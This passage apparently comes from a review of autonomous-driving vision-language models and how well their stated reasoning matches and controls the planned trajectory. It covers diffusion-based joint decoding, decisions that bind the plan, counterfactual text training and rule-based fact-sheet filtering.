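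Song and colleagues had found no such benefit on DriveMind, where the text only described the scene and named a decision. When the text includes distances and braking rates, the model can do the arithmetic there, so training is more likely to make the trajectory depend on the text.

The comparison is still between separately trained models, and the ones without reasoning may have been weak. They planned worse with eight cameras than with three, which suggests their training went poorly.

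Gao and colleagues say that the reasoning is coupled to the motion "by construction". This is true of the rule-based planners, but not necessarily of the network that learns to imitate them. They also promise more consistent rationales, but their tables contain only trajectory errors. A simple intervention would be to increase the distances to the red light in the text, keep the images fixed, and see whether the car stops further along the road.

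The text can also be poorly grounded in what the cameras capture. In the red-light example, it gives a count of 37 objects within range. A network's three forward-facing cameras probably don't capture all of them, so the network may learn to write a plausible number.

### Refining text and trajectory together

Most language models generate text from left to right, so a sentence can influence the waypoints that follow it but can't depend on them. *dVLM-AD* instead presents a diffusion language model that fills in a template with slots for the objects in the scene, an explanation, the intended behaviour and the waypoints. All the slots start masked. The model fills in some of the missing tokens, processes the whole template again, and repeats until none are missing, so in principle each slot can influence every other.

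*dVLM-AD* gives an example of the mismatch between commentary and plan that this design is meant to fix. With another vehicle ahead, a left-to-right model writes "slow down" but plans to be 1.23, 2.45, 4.67, 8.09 and 12.80 metres ahead at half-second intervals, which means accelerating from about 2.5 to 9.4 metres per second. In the same scene, the diffusion model also writes "slow down" and plans to stop after 1.34 metres.

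To measure agreement, the researchers used rules to convert each trajectory into a meta-action and compared it with the stated behaviour, giving less weight to trivial cases such as keeping lane and speed. On Waymo's collection of difficult drives, agreement was 80.1% for the diffusion model and 72.8% for a left-to-right model trained on the same data. The whole gain was in speed decisions, where agreement was 74.4% for the diffusion model and 59.7% for the left-to-right model. Steering agreement was nearly the same, at 85.7% and 85.9% respectively. On nuScenes, where the driving is simpler, the averages were 87.8% and 85.5%. The two models also started from different pretrained networks, so the order in which they write may not be the only cause of the difference.

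The form needs a fixed number of blanks, and the model tended to fill them all. With five blanks reserved for the steering decision, 43% of its answers were "right lane change", the longest phrase available, so the number of blanks evidently determined much of the commentary. Agreement on steering was only 26.5% until the researchers added a special token that lets the model close up unused blanks.

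Even with the fix, higher agreement doesn't show that the text governs the action. Since the text and the waypoints can now influence each other, the model could generate the waypoints early and then fill in a behaviour that describes them. No experiment in *dVLM-AD* edits the text, although the form would make this easy. An experimenter could write "speed up" in the behaviour slot, lock it, and let the model fill in the rest.

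The researchers also report that about 98% of the objects in the explanation match the model's own list of objects. This compares two parts of the model's output, so a pedestrian who appears in both but not in the image would still count as a match.

### Decisions that bind the trajectory

*Commit2Drive* comes closest to making the text govern the action. Its model states a speed decision together with a target, for example "slow to 4 metres per second". The researchers call this a commitment, and a fixed rule can read the same kind of decision from any trajectory. With $v_0$ for the present speed and $v_3$ for the speed at the end of the three-second plan,

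$$\Phi(a) = \begin{cases} \text{stop} & \text{if } v_3 < 0.5 \text{ m/s},\\ \text{slow} & \text{if } v_3 < v_0 - 1 \text{ m/s},\\ \text{accelerate} & \text{if } v_3 > v_0 + 1 \text{ m/s},\\ \text{keep} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the first line that applies decides. A plan that takes the car from 8 to 6.5 metres per second counts as "slow", and one that ends at 7.4 counts as "keep".

The planner receives the decision and its target as a numerical code, along with its own image features. If it were trained only on recorded drives, it could ignore the code, as Renz and colleagues had argued about instructions. The solution resembles SimLingo's Action Dreaming. For each scene, a program keeps the driver's path and generates versions with different speeds. For example, a car travelling at 8 metres per second covers 24 metres in three seconds if it keeps its speed, about 20 if it slows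 and about 10 if it stops. The planner has to reproduce every version that is safe and legal.

The alternatives here are different decisions by the model, rather than different instructions from a passenger as in Action Dreaming. *Commit2Drive* shows that this difference matters with a test that Renz and colleagues did not run. The researchers changed the decision stated in SimLingo's commentary and had the model plan again. SimLingo had learned to follow a passenger's instructions and did so on nearly all frames, but it followed its own altered commentary far less often.

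The researchers also forced the decisions of their own model and of MindDrive, the model they had built on.

| | MindDrive | Commit2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Plan follows a forced decision | 27–30% of frames | at least 99% |
| Stated decision differs from the plan | 83.5% | 1.8% |
| Stated decision differs from how the car then moves | 69.6% | 52.4% |

The first row is the strongest evidence of dependence for any model in this section, because the test changed only the decision while keeping the model fixed, and the rule covers the direction of the response as well as its size. Removing the alternative trajectories from training raised the mismatch between decision and plan from 2.0% to 25.0%, more than removing any other component did. Training on data in which only the decision distinguishes one target from another seems to make a planner depend on the decision.

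The result in the last row is much weaker. Each statement matches the plan made with it, but on more than half of the frames the commentary does not match what the car does over the next three seconds. This is because the model makes a new decision and a new plan at every step. It may state "slow", plan to slow down, and then change to "keep" half a second later, so that the car hardly slows. By contrast, SimLingo's stated decision differed from its plan on 49.3% of frames but from the car's later motion on only 21.0%. SimLingo's commentary would therefore have been a better guide for a passenger to what the car was about to do, although it has less control over the plan.

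The commitment also covers only speed, because the navigation command determines the path. It includes no reason for the manoeuvre, so forcing a decision tests only the manoeuvre. However, the model receives a list of detected objects and traffic lights when it decides, and these rule out some decisions, such as accelerating at a red light.

The drawback of such strong dependence, as Nguyen and colleagues described, is that the planner will carry out a mistaken decision as readily as a correct one. Commit2Drive has some protection from its list of detected objects, as long as the list includes the pedestrian. Its overall driving score on Bench2Drive was 78.5, compared with 73.2 for MindDrive on the same computer, so binding the plan to the decision did not make the driving worse.

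### Counterfactual reasoning that mostly made models cautious

Another approach has the model consider, before it acts, what would happen if it acted differently. *Commit2Drive* describes one such model, CF-VLA, as revising its stated meta-actions through counterfactual reflection. In November 2026, *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* examined how training on counterfactual text affects a model's decisions.

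The researchers trained five small open models, with one to seven billion parameters, on videos of road accidents. Each model learned to describe what happened and then choose between stopping, decelerating and keeping speed. A second version of each model also learned to explain, before choosing, how the accident would have been avoided without its cause.

The counterfactual text shifted most models towards caution. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 21.7% to 45.7% on "stop" cases but fell from 59.3% to 45.1% on "keep speed" cases. That could be a reasonable trade-off in accident videos, but on videos without an accident, the same model chose to stop or decelerate 69% of the time, compared with 25% for the version without counterfactual text. Reinforcement learning didn't remove the difference.

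A model that had learned to reason about causes should change its decision when the cause is removed. The researchers masked the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object, or a patch of background, and counted how often the decision changed. People changed their decisions mainly when the cause was masked. Qwen2.5-VL with counterfactual training changed its decision in 52.4% of cases when the cause was masked, 54.6% for an irrelevant object and 51.9% for background. The other models' rates also varied little with what was masked.

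When the researchers inserted a sentence about a hazard into ordinary videos, the counterfactually trained Qwen2.5-VL stopped or decelerated 72% of the time, compared with 79% for a neutral sentence. As with ORION, adding text affected the decision, but the text's meaning did not have the expected effect.

The shift towards caution might also explain some of the benefits that other teams have credited to counterfactual reasoning. The researchers compared trajectory-planning models trained with and without an existing counterfactual dataset. Those trained with it moved sideways by at least 0.3 metres in 3.1% of scenes, while those trained without it did so in 8.9%. Most nuScenes drives are straight, so a model that rarely turns or changes lane can get a low average error without reasoning any better.

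These results don't rule out every use of counterfactuals. The accident study used small general-purpose models that chose among three manoeuvres, and its counterfactuals were only text. Commit2Drive's training instead pairs each alternative decision with a trajectory that carries it out, so the model can't reduce its error by becoming more cautious in every situation.

### Stated facts as a filter on the planner's paths

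Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, kept language out of the planner. They froze Drive-JEPA, a planner that proposes 32 candidate paths and picks the one it scores highest. A separate vision-language model wrote a fact sheet about the scene, with details such as the state of the traffic light, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the free space on either side. The researchers then tried different ways of using these facts to influence which path was chosen.

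Two trained components took the fact sheet as input. One re-ranked the candidate paths, and the other was a retrained version of the planner's output layers. Neither showed a detectable benefit. The alternative was a set of fixed rules that remove any path that contradicts the fact sheet. For instance, a path fails if it crosses the stop line at a red light or passes within half a metre of a listed road user. If the sheet gives a free distance of 20 metres, the path may extend 23 metres at most. The planner then selects the path it ranks highest among those that remain, or keeps its original choice if none do.

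On navhard, a set of difficult scenes, the rules raised the driving score by 2.4 points. Replacing the correct fact sheets with ones from other scenes lowered the score by 3.5 points. This is good evidence that the content of the facts affected the driving, but it is less clear that the facts improved it. A control that altered the path in the same frames without using any facts came within 2.0 points of the rules' score, and the confidence interval for that difference included zero.

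The problem was partly that the model misread real scenes. It missed about a third of red lights, and in one scene in five it described the road as clear when the car had to stop. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the advantage over the corresponding control grew to 3.6 points, and its confidence interval no longer included zero.

Jain and colleagues also built a stronger system around the planner, with a better way of scoring paths and a memory of the previous plan. This raised the score on navhard from 41.2 to 51.8 without using any stated facts. Limiting the car to the stated free distance added only 0.3 points to that, and lowered the score by 2.0 points on a larger set of ordinary scenes. The limit helped mainly where the frozen planner would have failed on its own.

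In this last form, the text can shorten a path but not extend it, which implements the safeguard that the June tests of Alpamayo 1.5 suggested.

The rules also make part of the driving easy to explain. If they remove a path because the fact sheet lists a red light, that entry is the reason, whether or not the light was red. But the rules explain only the frames in which they intervene. In all other frames, the planner chooses its path for reasons that aren't on the fact sheet.

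### Tests of grounding, agreement and dependence

The table lists the tests that the researchers ran on each method. For grounding, it counts only comparisons with the scene, not with the model's other outputs.

| Method | Grounding | Agreement | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | Yes: 69.2% of scene descriptions fit the image, graded by Gemini | Yes: waypoints fit the meta-action in 82.5% of cases, graded by Gemini | No edits to the text |
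| Neuro-Symbolic Drive | No | No | No, only planning error with and without reasoning |
| dVLM-AD | No | Yes: 80.1% on Waymo, by rule | No |
| Commit2Drive | Review of training labels | Yes: 98.2% with the plan, 47.6% with the car's later motion | Yes: at least 99% of forced speed decisions followed |
| Counterfactual text training | Yes: masking the cause had no special effect | No | In part: inserted text changed decisions, but not according to its meaning |
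| Fact check on a frozen planner | Yes: facts compared with maps and annotations | Built in: the rules remove paths that contradict the facts | Yes: facts from other scenes lowered the score by 3.5 points |
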